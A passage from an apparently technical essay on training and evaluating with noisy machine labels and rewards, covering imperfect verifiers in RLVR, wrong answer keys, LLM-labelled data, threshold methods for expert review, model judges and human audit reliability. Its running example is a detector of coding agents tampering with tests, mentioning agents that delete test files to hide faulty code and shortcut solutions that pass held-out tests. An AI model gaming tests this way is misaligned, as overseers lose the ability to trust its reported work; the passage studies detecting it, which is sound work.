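Their "forward" correction avoids the division and needs only $b$. It multiplies each answer's influence on the model by $b$ if the check accepted the answer and by $b-1$ if the check rejected it (here 0.2 and −0.8). These weights average to zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average training leaves right answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely.

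To estimate $b$, a small model re-reads a random sample of the answers that the rule rejected. Suppose the rule accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the small model re-reads 40 of the rejected ones and finds 15 of them right. That implies the rule wrongly rejected 150 of the 400, so $b$ is 150/(600 + 150), or 20%. The estimate depends on the small model's verdicts and on the rule accepting almost no wrong answers. It can be rough, though. With a true $b$ of 20%, the forward correction performed about equally well across estimates from 10% to 30%.

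Either correction has almost no effect on training if the rewards are then standardised, as they usually are in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used RLVR method. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Because the original rewards are only 0 or 1, both corrections amount to shifting and stretching them, and standardisation removes any shift or stretch. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass that step.

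One test of the forward correction used a real rule-based checker and four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with scores averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 25.2% before training, 41.1% after training on the checker's uncorrected rewards, and 43.1% with the correction. Training on the uncorrected rewards accounted for 15.9 of the 17.9 points gained, which is good evidence for training on imperfect rewards. Across the four models, the correction added between 1.4 and 2.4 points.

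Replacing the rule with a model judge gave much worse results. Trained on the judge's rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 29.6%, and Llama-3.2-3B ended at 8.7%, below its score of 12.6% before training.

Another experiment by Cai and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the formula. They made the rate of wrongful rejection depend on the format of the answer, 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and had the check accept 20% of wrong answers in every format. Right answers still earned more on average than wrong ones in each format. Yet uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Error rates that sum to less than 1 therefore don't guarantee that a real training run will improve the model. The corrections worked even though they wrongly assumed constant error rates.

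### Slower learning or a different result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether noisy rewards merely slow learning down or change where it ends. They write $J$ for the gap $1-a-b$, a quantity known as Youden's index, and follow the probability $p$ that the model answers a given question wrongly. In their simplified version of GRPO it changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

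where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the observed reward. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is below zero, they take over, and at exactly zero nothing changes on average.

Above the threshold, noise slows training. At $J = 0.5$, training takes about twice as many steps to reach the same point. The two error rates of the model judge that Gupta and Joshi cite add up to almost exactly 0.5, so its $J$ is about 0.5. If the judge's errors were random, a team using it would need about twice as many training steps.

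The delay is longer late in training, at least if the check rejects some right answers. If the check rejects no right answers, the remaining error eventually shrinks with the square of the training time, so cutting it to a tenth takes a run about three times as long. If it rejects some, the error shrinks only in proportion to the training time, and the same cut takes a run ten times as long. Rejecting right answers therefore slows a team that wants near-perfect accuracy more than one that wants a quick improvement.

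To test the threshold, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code, adding artificial errors at different rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. The errors followed set rates, as the theory assumes, so the result confirms the theory only under that assumption. The prediction that noisy and clean training end at the same accuracy also assumes unlimited training. It applies only to questions the model sometimes gets right, since this kind of training can only strengthen answers the model already produces.

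### Learning from answer keys that are all wrong

Two papers from 2025 seemed to show that models tolerate even worse rewards. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe both and dispute what people have concluded from them. Lv and colleagues reported large gains on the MATH-500 benchmark even after flipping up to 40% of the rewards at random. The formula allows for this, since $a$ and $b$ are then both 0.4 and $J$ is still 0.2. (Zhu and Kang object that practical checkers are usually fixed rules, which make the same error every time.)

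Shao and colleagues trained a model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong and reported accuracy on MATH-500 within 5% of what the same model reached with correct keys. They explained the result by arguing that training brings out reasoning patterns the model had already learned.

If the keys really were all wrong, the result would contradict the theory. A wrong key makes the check reject every right answer to that question, so $b$ is 1, and accept any wrong answer that matches the key, so $a$ is above 0. Then $a + b$ exceeds 1, and the reward favours wrong answers. Shao and colleagues took their wrong keys from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own mistakes, so the model was likely to give answers that matched them.

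Zhu and Kang drew 20 of these "incorrect" keys at random, checked them by hand, and found that eight were correct. Some had been marked incorrect because the problem had several valid answers and the original solution listed only one. Others had been marked incorrect because the rule that compared answers did not match the same answer written in another format.

They then rebuilt the dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed all the correct answers it could find for each problem, a rule compared the dataset's key with that list, and GPT-5 judged the keys that the rule had not matched. The researchers read 100 random items, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions, ran it again and read a new sample. The last sample of 100 contained no judge errors, which by the rule of three puts the upper bound on the judge's error rate near 3%. This process removed 16.4% of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with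 keys that they consider truly wrong.

After GRPO training on these keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys. It was also 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC, two sets of school competition problems. That was no better than the accuracy of a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Keys of random whole numbers were worse still, and left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% lower than before training.

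Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong keys. The loss was 1.5% when 10% of the keys were wrong, and it grew steadily to 9.8% when every key was wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training algorithms with half the keys wrong. All five ended 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO on clean data. One was the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, supplied with the true noise rate. Its failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because wrong keys make $b$ equal to 1 on some questions and 0 on others, which an average rate cannot describe. The correction may also have had no effect. Zhu and Kang list GRPO's usual reward calculation for every algorithm in the comparison, and its standardisation step would have cancelled the correction if they applied the correction first.

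### How well the reply holds up

With eight correct keys out of 20, the 95% interval described earlier puts the true share of correct keys between 19% and 64%. The 16.4% that Zhu and Kang removed lies below that range. If the true share were 16.4%, only about 1% of random samples of 20 would contain eight or more correct keys.

The two figures may differ by chance or because they measure different things. The hand check of 100 items tested whether the judge had compared each key correctly with the list from GPT-5 Pro. If the list lacked a valid answer, the judge could make the comparison correctly and still leave a correct key in the "wrong" set. The 3% bound therefore covers the judge's errors but not gaps in the list. The people who read the first 20 items may also have judged borderline answers more generously than the final instructions allowed. And researchers are more likely to follow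 up and publish a small pilot sample when its result is striking, so such samples tend to overstate the problem.

Wrong keys are still harmful. Any correct keys left in the "wrong" set would have helped the model trained on it, so the true loss from wrong keys would be greater than 8 to 10%.

It is still not entirely clear why Shao and colleagues saw so small a loss. A straight line between the losses at 10% and 100% wrong keys gives a loss of about 8% at 83.6% wrong, but they reported no more than 5%. The real relationship may not be a straight line, the dataset may have contained more correct keys than the pipeline removed, or the two teams' training runs may have differed in other ways.

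The paper's best evidence for training on imperfect labels is a loss of only 1.5% when 10% of the answer keys were wrong. Training still rewards the right answer on nine questions in ten, and skill gained on those carries over to the rest. The loss could also be partly chance, because two years of AIME contain only 60 problems and a single problem changes that score by 1.7 points. Many teams would accept a loss of this size to avoid checking thousands of keys, although Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe.

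Accuracy fell more when the errors were real and much more frequent. Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn questions in plain English into database queries. Human annotators had written its reference answers. One author corrected a random sample of 600 items and another verified each correction, and 372 items (62%) needed changes. The researchers then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on each version of the sample and tested them on a set whose labels another group had already corrected. Models trained on the original items were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

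This shows that correcting 372 items helped a good deal. Both versions had the same 600 questions, so the experiment did not test whether more data can outweigh cleaner data. A company with a fixed budget might have to make that choice, for example between 600 corrected items and 6,000 uncorrected ones.

### Errors that pass from labeller to model

If a labelling model's errors were random, a smaller model trained on its labels should be clearly better than the labeller, because the errors would average out. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) provides a test of this. Named entity recognition means finding names in a text, such as those of people, places and chemicals, and assigning each a type. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100, on test sets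 with clean labels.

| Dataset | Small model, clean training labels | Small model, machine training labels | Labelling model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

The small model beat its labeller only on NoiseBench, and by less than a point. Clean labels would have added between 9 and 17 points.

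Merdjanovska and colleagues also checked where the trained model went wrong. Of the names it missed, 78.9% were in places where the labelling model had also made an error. The share was 81.1% for names with a partly wrong boundary, but only 55.1% for names with the wrong type. This overlap alone does not prove that the trained model learned its errors from the labels, because some names are hard for any model. A model trained on clean labels would probably miss some of the same names, but the paper does not report the overlap for such a model. The F1 scores are stronger evidence because they compare the same small model with and without the faulty labels.

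Training methods designed for noisy labels recovered little of this loss. The paper's new methods ignore a label during training if the model disagrees with it and the model's confidence falls below a threshold. The best version for each dataset gained 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, but applying one threshold to all kinds of disagreement often gave worse results than doing nothing. In 9 of the 12 sets of machine labels, the best version targeted that set's most common type of error. The paper notes that identifying this type takes a small set of clean labels. The loss came mainly from the wrong labels themselves rather than from having too few correct ones. In a separate test, the researchers used the clean labels to remove every wrong label before training, and the model scored close to what it reached with fully clean data.

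Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, explain why collecting more labels from the same source does not help. Let $P$ be the true probabilities of each label for a given text, $P_S$ the labelling model's, and $\hat P$ those of the classifier trained on its labels. The classifier's expected error is then roughly

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + E\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat P)\big],$$

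where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. More data shrinks the second term, because the classifier learns to imitate the labeller more closely. The first term stays the same. Random errors also make the first term larger than zero, but at moderate rates they usually leave the correct label as the most likely one, so the classifier can still decide correctly. Systematic errors can put the wrong label on top.

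Lu and Smith trained RoBERTa, a small text classifier, on labels from two Qwen2.5 models and on the datasets' original labels. It classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.8% accuracy when trained on the original labels, and with 93.3% and 93.0% accuracy when trained on the machine labels. The difference is negligible, so paying people to label the reviews would have wasted money.

The results were worse on harder tasks. For sorting products into categories, labels from the smaller Qwen model cut accuracy from 96.3% to 66.1%, while labels from the larger one cut it only to 92.7%. For classifying tweets as hateful or merely offensive, labels from the larger model cut accuracy from 91.1% to 83.9%, but the average F1 over the classes fell further, from 75.2 to 56.5. Lu and Smith found that the labelling model and the classifier did badly on the same rare classes. Tampering is also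 rare, at about 4% of the company's records.

### Test labels from the same machine

Suppose the company sets aside a fifth of its records as a test set and scores the detector against the labelling agent's labels. A detector that reproduces those labels exactly, mistakes included, scores 100%, while one that is always right is marked wrong on every record the agent mislabelled. With the error rates of the invented example, the two would compare as follows.

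| Detector | Precision and recall against the agent's labels | True precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the labelling agent | 100% and 100% | 85% and 78% |
| Always right | 78% and 85% | 100% and 100% |

The test ranks the detectors in the wrong order, and a larger test set would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice. Random errors in the test labels would do less harm. They would lower the score of any good detector, but no detector could predict them, so the always-right one would still come out ahead if $a+b$ were below 1. But the detector has learned to reproduce the shared error, so at least some test labels must come from a source that does not make the same mistake in order to reveal it. This is why Merdjanovska and colleagues scored their models on clean test labels, and why Zhu and Kang used a corrected test set for database queries.

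A short training run can expose problems that no label audit would find, such as a task too hard for the model or a badly chosen learning rate. But the numbers that a team sees during training depend on the same labels, which weakens the claim that a short run teaches more than reading the labels does. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys came from the model's own habitual mistakes and were easy to match. On the benchmarks, the model trained on correct keys kept improving until about step 600, while the one trained on wrong keys peaked at around step 200 and then declined, so a trial that ended at step 200 would have missed the decline.

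One run may also be a poor guide because results vary more when the labels are machine-made. Lu and Smith repeated each experiment five times. On the tweets, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points with the original labels and 5.3 points with labels from the larger model. With such labels, a difference of a few points doesn't mean much unless the trial is repeated several times.

### Where each view is right

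Training first makes sense when the errors are mostly unrelated to anything the model could detect in the data, and when $a+b$ is well below 1 in every slice that matters, not just overall. The team also needs test labels that do not share the labeller's mistakes, and it must be able to discard a bad model without losing much. Film reviews and a mathematics dataset with 10% wrong keys and a reliable benchmark both meet these conditions. For these, a careful audit would mostly confirm that the labels are good enough.

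Reading the labels first makes sense when one cause produces many of the errors, when the examples of interest are rare, or when the labeller also labelled the test set. All three conditions apply to the company's detector. More records from the same labelling agent would contain the same error about tidying up, and a correction based on the average rates would not remove it.

The same overall error rate can come from scattered mistakes or from one repeated mistake, so someone has to read some of the records to tell which it is, though a first look is often enough. A company that still prefers to train on imperfect labels can also use the full audit. The 300 unflagged records give a rough estimate of missed tampering, the reader's notes show which type of error is most common, and all 400 records can serve as a small independent test set if the company keeps them out of the training data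 and adjusts the scores for the heavier sampling of flagged records.

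## The case for letting models do most of the checking

The audit of the invented company's labels covered 400 of 50,000 records and found 21 wrong ones, which leaves about 760 in the file. An audit measures the errors but corrects only those in the sampled records. Correcting the rest by hand would mean reading the other 49,600 records, because the missed cases of tampering could be anywhere among them. At three minutes each, that would take 2,480 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

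People who want models to do most of the checking point out that a model can read every record. Models and algorithms also find errors that people have overlooked for years, as Northcutt and colleagues' algorithm did in some of the most widely used test sets. Human reviewers accomplish more when they check records whose labels are likely to change. When Wu and colleagues checked an agent's labels, they made 0.57 changes per record on the random sample and 1.08 on the extra records the agent marked as low confidence.

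A model can be confident and wrong, but some statistical methods now use its confidence to direct human work without assuming that the confidence is justified.

### Expert labels above a threshold

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) combines cheap machine labels with expensive expert ones so that the finished dataset has a known limit on its error rate. Each of the $n$ records has a machine label and an uncertainty score $U_i$, such as one minus the model's stated confidence. Experts first label a small random sample, which is used to set an uncertainty threshold. They then label every record whose uncertainty reaches that threshold.

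For any score $u$, let $L^u$ be the share of the whole dataset that has both a wrong machine label and an uncertainty of at most $u$. This share can only grow as $u$ rises. Nobody knows its true value, but the sample gives an upper confidence bound on it, $\hat L^u(\alpha)$, which falls below the true value with probability at most $\alpha$. If the company will accept an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the lowest score at which the bound exceeds that rate:

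$$\hat u = \min\{U_i : \hat L^{U_i}(\alpha) > \varepsilon\}.$$

Records below $\hat u$ keep their machine labels, and experts label all the others. With $Y_i$ for the expert's label and $\tilde Y_i$ for the one in the finished dataset, the guarantee is

$$P\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\tilde Y_i \neq Y_i\} \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are both 5%, then in at least 95% of repetitions, at most 5% of the finished labels are wrong. The probability comes only from the random sampling, so the guarantee holds for any dataset and any uncertainty scores, including useless ones. The guarantee assumes that the experts are right.

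Let $u^*$ be the score at which the true share of errors first exceeds $\varepsilon$. The finished labels can exceed the error limit $\varepsilon$ only if the procedure sets its threshold above $u^*$. That requires the bound at $u^*$ to be lower than the true share there, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. Because errors only accumulate as the score rises, the bound has to hold only at $u^*$, and the procedure doesn't need to correct for testing many thresholds.

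Suppose the company applies the method to its 2,000 flagged records, of which 300 are wrong, and accepts an error rate of 5%. Suppose also, for now, that the labelling agent is least certain where it makes mistakes. Experts label a random sample of 400 records. The table divides the flagged records into five bands of 400 by uncertainty and counts the errors in the sample from the lowest band upwards.

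| Uncertainty band | Errors in the sample up to this band | 95% upper bound, as a share of all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1 | 1.2% |
| Second | 4 | 2.3% |
| Third | 12 | 4.8% |
| Fourth | 28 | 9.5% |
| Highest | 60 | 18.3% |

The bound passes 5% in the fourth band, so the 1,200 records in the lowest three bands keep their machine labels and experts label the top 800. (The actual procedure sets the threshold at a single record rather than a band.) The sample already included 160 of those 800, so experts label 1,040 records in total. The machine labels the other 960, which reduces expert labeling by 48%. About 60 of the 1,200 low-uncertainty labels were wrong, and experts corrected 12 of them in the sample. The other 48 are 2.4% of the flagged records.

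With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, the method saved between 14% and 60% of the expert work on real datasets, with the largest saving on ImageNet photographs. With labels from GPT-4o, it saved 14% on the political leaning of news articles, 18% on misinformation and 28% on whether headlines treat global warming as serious. Experts still supplied most of the labels in all three text tasks. Using GPT-4o's labels alone would have left 19% to 38% of them wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and a more accurate one would probably save more.

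A fixed confidence cut-off was less reliable. Accepting every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% gave an error rate of 3.0% on the news articles but 10.1% on the headlines.

### Where the average hides a bad slice

The guarantee limits the average error across the dataset the company runs the method on. If the company used all 50,000 records, only 1.6% of the machine labels would be wrong. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 16 errors, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at 2.4%. That is below 5% at every threshold, so the experts would label nothing beyond the sample. The guarantee would hold, but about 15% of the flags would still be wrong, including about 96% of those from the coding agent that cleans up after itself. To protect the flagged records, the company has to run the method on them separately.

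Confident errors cause a different problem. In the invented data, 240 of the 300 wrong flags come from that tidying slice. Suppose the labelling agent gives all 250 records in the slice its lowest uncertainty scores, because deleting a test file looks like obvious tampering. The bound then passes 5% within the first 70 or so records, so the experts have to label about 1,950 of the 2,000 records, and the 50 or so labels left to the machine are almost all wrong. The guarantee still holds, since 50 errors in 2,000 is 2.5%, but the company has saved almost nothing.

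Candès and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model is always wrong on one group, where its uncertainty is low, and always right on another, where its uncertainty is high. The experts would then label the entire second group, where the model made no mistakes.

The paper's remedy is to adjust the scores group by group. If an extra sample shows that labels in the tidying slice are usually wrong, the method raises their uncertainty scores and sends all 250 records to the experts. The other 1,750 records contain only 60 errors. A sample of 400 would again bound their error rate at about 4.8%, so they can keep their machine labels. The total falls from about 1,950 expert labels to 600 plus the extra sample. But someone first has to think of grouping the records by coding agent. In the paper's own test, grouping news articles by the leaning of their source raised the saving only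 from 13.7% to 16.7%.

### A limit on the labels the machine keeps

A company may prefer to discard the uncertain records instead of paying experts to label them. It then needs to know the error rate among the machine labels it keeps. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit this quantity directly. For a set $R$ of accepted labels, they guarantee that

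$$E\left[\frac{\text{number of wrong labels in } R}{\max(|R|,\,1)}\right] \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is now the permitted error rate.

Experts label a random calibration sample to identify the machine's mistakes in it. For each remaining record, the method calculates roughly what share of those mistakes had lower uncertainty than the record's label. A small share is evidence that the label is correct, because the machine was rarely that certain when it made a mistake in the sample. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to run many statistical tests at once, then sets how small the share must be, adjusted for how often the machine makes mistakes.

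In an informal comparison on ImageNet with a weak classifier, the earlier method, probably approximately correct labelling, was set to allow 10% errors in the whole dataset. Of the machine labels it kept, 12.9% or 18.5% were wrong, depending on the confidence level. Its guarantee covers only the dataset as a whole, where the correct expert labels brought the error rate down. With selective labelling and a 10% target, 9.9% of the kept labels were wrong.

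Selective labelling would also handle the confident tidying errors differently, probably by accepting no labels at all. Most of the known mistakes would have very low uncertainty, so hardly any label could be clearly more certain than they are. The company would save no work, but it would avoid keeping fifty bad labels under a valid guarantee.

The new guarantee limits only the average error rate over many repetitions, but a company usually runs the method once. Huang and colleagues repeated one experiment 1,000 times with a target error rate of 10%. Even with 1,000 calibration records, the error rate exceeded the target in 48% of runs, although it stayed below 11.4% in nine runs out of ten. With 100 calibration records, it stayed below 13.9% in nine runs out of ten.

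The share of labels the method accepts depends on the task and the model. With a 10% target on medical exam questions, it accepted 55% of the answers from a large Llama model but only 21% of those from a small one. The limit is still an average, now over the accepted labels. An extension applies the limit to each group separately, but someone again has to name the groups.

### Confidence as a guide to sampling

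A model's confidence can also make an ordinary hand audit more precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and state how likely they were to be right. The auditor groups the answers by stated confidence and treats each group as a slice, sampling and weighting as described earlier. The estimate is valid even if the stated confidence is far too high, as it often was in the study. On MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, all eight models were overconfident, one by almost 60 percentage points.

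GPT-5.5 correctly answered 80.5% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark. Because the correct answers were known, the researchers could simulate 5,000 audits at each sample size. With 200 human labels spread across confidence groups in proportion to their size, the typical error of the estimate was 2.5 points. A plain random sample would need about 250 labels for the same precision. Giving each group an equal number of labels raised the typical error to 4.6 points, about what 75 plain random labels would give, because most answers were in one high-confidence group that received too few labels. An auditor who concentrates on doubtful records can therefore end up with a worse estimate than one who ignores confidence.

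Choi and colleagues also tested whether a second model could replace some of the human labels. The second model judges every answer, and the auditor corrects its acceptance rate $q$ for its known mistakes. In the notation of the previous section, where $a$ is the share of wrong answers it accepts and $b$ the share of right answers it rejects, the estimated accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

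Someone still has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from human labels, and dividing by a small $1-a-b$ magnifies any error in those estimates. This method is practical only if it takes fewer human labels than measuring the accuracy directly.

Using a model as a judge usually required more human labels than having people read the answers directly. When eight models judged one another's answers, the judge saved human labels in only six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. The largest saving was about 31%, when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as direct reading. Its accuracy means little here, because a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 81%.

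These figures favour the judge because they assume unlimited free verdicts and answers already sorted into right and wrong. When the researchers included the cost of verdicts, using the judge in the least favourable of the six pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than about 21 dollars. The company should therefore measure its error rate by reading records directly, even if it later uses models to search for individual errors.

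### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to correct a model's individual verdicts. The task is to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A model judge first chooses an answer in every pair, and people check a few of these choices. A small network then estimates how likely each remaining choice is to match a person's. The method adjusts these estimates using similar pairs, passes evidence from trusted pairs to nearby uncertain ones, and selects more pairs for people to check. It repeats this until the estimates settle.

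AURA most clearly reduced the need for human labels on mathematics questions with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The judge agreed with people in 62.4% of pairs. AURA raised this to 65.6% with about 99 human labels, while a random forest, a standard learning method, needed 582 to reach 65.5%. On coding questions judged by GPT-5.4, AURA raised agreement from 63.9% to 67.2% with about 101 labels. The simpler methods used 590 labels and slightly lowered agreement.

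Correction raised strong judges' agreement with humans by about 2 to 4 points, so about a third of the corrected verdicts on coding questions still differed from the human ones. Weak judges gained more than 20 points. One small Qwen model's agreement on coding rose from 53.7% to 77.7% with 279 human labels, while a random forest with the same input features and 1,777 labels reached 59.2%. A gain that large needs independent replication, particularly because results across the five runs spanned almost 10 points.

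The method can also make labels worse. In one test on coding questions, the full method raised agreement from the judge's original 63.6% to 66.9%. Without the step that passes evidence between pairs, agreement fell to 53.4%, because the method then reversed more than 2,000 of 2,820 verdicts. In simulations, accuracy fell below where it started when good and bad verdicts looked alike and each had many features. A company could notice either failure only with human labels that the method had never used.

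Choosing which pairs people should read added little. In the same coding test, AURA gained 3.3 points with its own selection and 2.8 points when people checked random pairs. A random sample can also give an unbiased estimate of the judge's error rate.

### From 30% to 99% of known errors

The best evidence that models can find errors comes from tests on research papers. Between January and April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of public policies. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much, so Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured whether models could do it. They listed types of error in CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) and built a benchmark that tests whether a checker detects known errors of those types.

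Eighteen months before the study, the first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one of the best, Codex 5.6 Sol, found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. Objections to model checkers based on their performance in early 2025 are therefore out of date.

Planted errors make recall easy to measure because the right answer is known in advance. They can't show how often a checker finds kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant. The 99% recall was also for papers with a single known error. Recall fell when a paper contained more than one, and a file of machine labels may contain hundreds. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott add that the checkers' confidence scores are still too unreliable to show when a person can skip the review. Threshold methods would remain valid with such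 scores but would save less work.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, since a checker that reported every possible error in every paper would have perfect recall. The benchmark measures precision separately by having an expert judge whether reported errors are real. The researchers ran that test on Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the 99% recall and the precision result come from different models.

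False alarms matter more when most labels are right. Suppose a checker reads the company's 50,000 records, finds 99% of the 780 wrong labels, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. It reports 772 real errors and 2,461 false alarms, so only 24% of its reports are right, and letting it change labels automatically would do more harm than good. But a person could review all 3,233 reports in about 162 hours, instead of 2,500 for the whole file, and would find nearly every error. This reduction in work is the strongest practical argument for model checking, provided the 99% detection rate applies to the company's own errors.

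### When two checkers share their mistakes

Many teams add a second checker for safety. How much it helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss a share $m$ of the wrong labels, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$. The share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

The table applies this to the 300 wrong flags when each checker misses 20% of them.

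| Correlation between misses | Wrong flags that pass both checkers | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 55 | 8% |
| 1 (identical) | 60 | 0% |

One checker lets 60 wrong flags through. Adding a second checker with the same 80% recall reduces this to 12 if its errors are independent of the first's, but only to 55 if their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

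A checker can also make the same mistakes as the labeller. Suppose the second model works from the same definition as the labelling agent and also treats any deleted test as tampering. It might confirm 228 of the 240 wrong flags in the tidying slice while catching 54 of the 60 scattered errors. Its recall would be 90% on the scattered errors but only 22% overall. A benchmark made up of scattered errors would show recall near 90% and would not reveal the problem. Adding more models that make the same mistake would not help, even if the pipeline kept only the flags on which all of them agreed.

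Judges often accept the mistakes of other models. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 40% of the wrong answers it judged, none of which were its own. Some of those questions may be hard for every model, and the figure does not show how far two judges' mistakes overlap. The company can roughly estimate that overlap from the audit it has already done, by having a second model judge the 18 records that the reader found were wrongly flagged, without seeing the reader's verdicts. If the second model also calls 16 of them tampering, the 95% interval for the share of wrong flags it would confirm is 65% to 99%, and that model isn't worth using as it stands.

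### Different models, running the code, and reading what passed

People who favour model checking have three replies to the problem of shared mistakes. The first is to use models that differ. On the news articles, probably approximately correct labelling saved 14% of the expert work with GPT-4o and 8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Candès and colleagues trained a program to choose between the two models for each article, the saving rose to 42%. This increase is hard to explain if both models fail on the same articles with the same confidence. But the program also learned new uncertainty scores from a set of expert-labelled articles, which may account for some of the gain. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, especially if they receive the same flawed definition.

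A checker can also run code instead of rereading the record. For the tidying records, it could restore the deleted test file and run the coding agent's solution against it. If the solution passes, the deletion did not hide faulty code, and the flag is wrong by the company's definition. The test result would be the same even if the checking model tended to label every deletion as tampering. This check only works if the original tests and environment still exist, and any faults in the tests can make its result wrong. It would miss the shortcut solutions that Gabor and colleagues found, which passed even the held-out tests.

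The most general reply is to have a person read a random sample of the records that the checkers passed. In the example, the checker that shares the tidying error catches 66 of the 300 wrong flags and, if it raises no false alarms, passes 1,934 flags. Of these, 234 (12%) are wrong, so a first random sample of 30 would almost certainly include at least one. Reading only the records on which the models disagree would never reveal this error, because the models agree on the records that contain it.

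The company can therefore leave the search to models and still have people check some of the flags that no model marked as doubtful. If a person reads 100 of these at random and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the share of such flags that are wrong is about 3%. This bound holds regardless of how many models checked the flags or which mistakes the models share, as long as the person judges the flags correctly.

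## How far the human check can itself be trusted

A clean sample of 100 flags gives a 3% upper bound on the error rate only if the reader recognises every error. If they recognise 70% of errors, the bound rises to about 4.2%. A reader who believes, like the labelling agent, that deleting any test file is tampering will miss every case where the deletion was only tidying, so a clean sample from that reader is no evidence that such errors are rare.

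People who distrust hand checks can object that an audit only compares one fallible labeller with another, and a confidence interval does not resolve that objection.

### What a 10% result can mean

Let $e$ be the true share of wrong labels, $s$ the share of wrong labels that the reader catches, and $c$ the share of right labels that the reader clears. The observed error rate is then

$$r = e\,s + (1-e)(1-c).$$

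The first term counts real errors and the second counts right labels that the reader wrongly rejects. Solving for the true rate gives

$$e = \frac{r-(1-c)}{s+c-1}.$$

This is the correction that Choi and colleagues applied to a model judge, with a person in the judge's place.

Suppose the reader rejects 10 labels out of 100. If they never reject a right label but catch only half of the wrong ones, the true error rate is 0.10/0.50, or 20%. If they catch 90% of the wrong labels but also reject 8% of the right ones, the true error rate is (0.10 − 0.08)/(0.90 − 0.08), or 2.4%, and about eight of the ten rejections are mistakes. The company might well repair the labels in the first case and train the detector in the second.

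To estimate $s$ and $c$, the company needs records whose correct labels it already knows. These estimates are rough too. A reader who rejects 4 of 50 labels known to be right has an estimated false-rejection rate of 8%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 19%. If the rate is 2% instead of 8%, the formula's estimate of the error rate rises from 2.4% to about 9%. If the rate is above 10%, the formula gives a negative error rate. The correction is therefore more useful for showing how much a result depends on the reader than for producing a precise figure.

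False rejections can also be caught more simply, by rereading every rejected record. This takes little time, since the company's first audit found only 21 errors. It matters most for the unflagged records, where the reader found 3 cases of tampering in 300. Someone who mistakenly sees tampering in 1% of clean records would report about three cases even if there were none, and the estimate of 480 missed cases would come entirely from the reader's mistakes. Finding errors the reader missed takes longer, because they could be anywhere among the other 379 records.

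### Seeing the machine's label first

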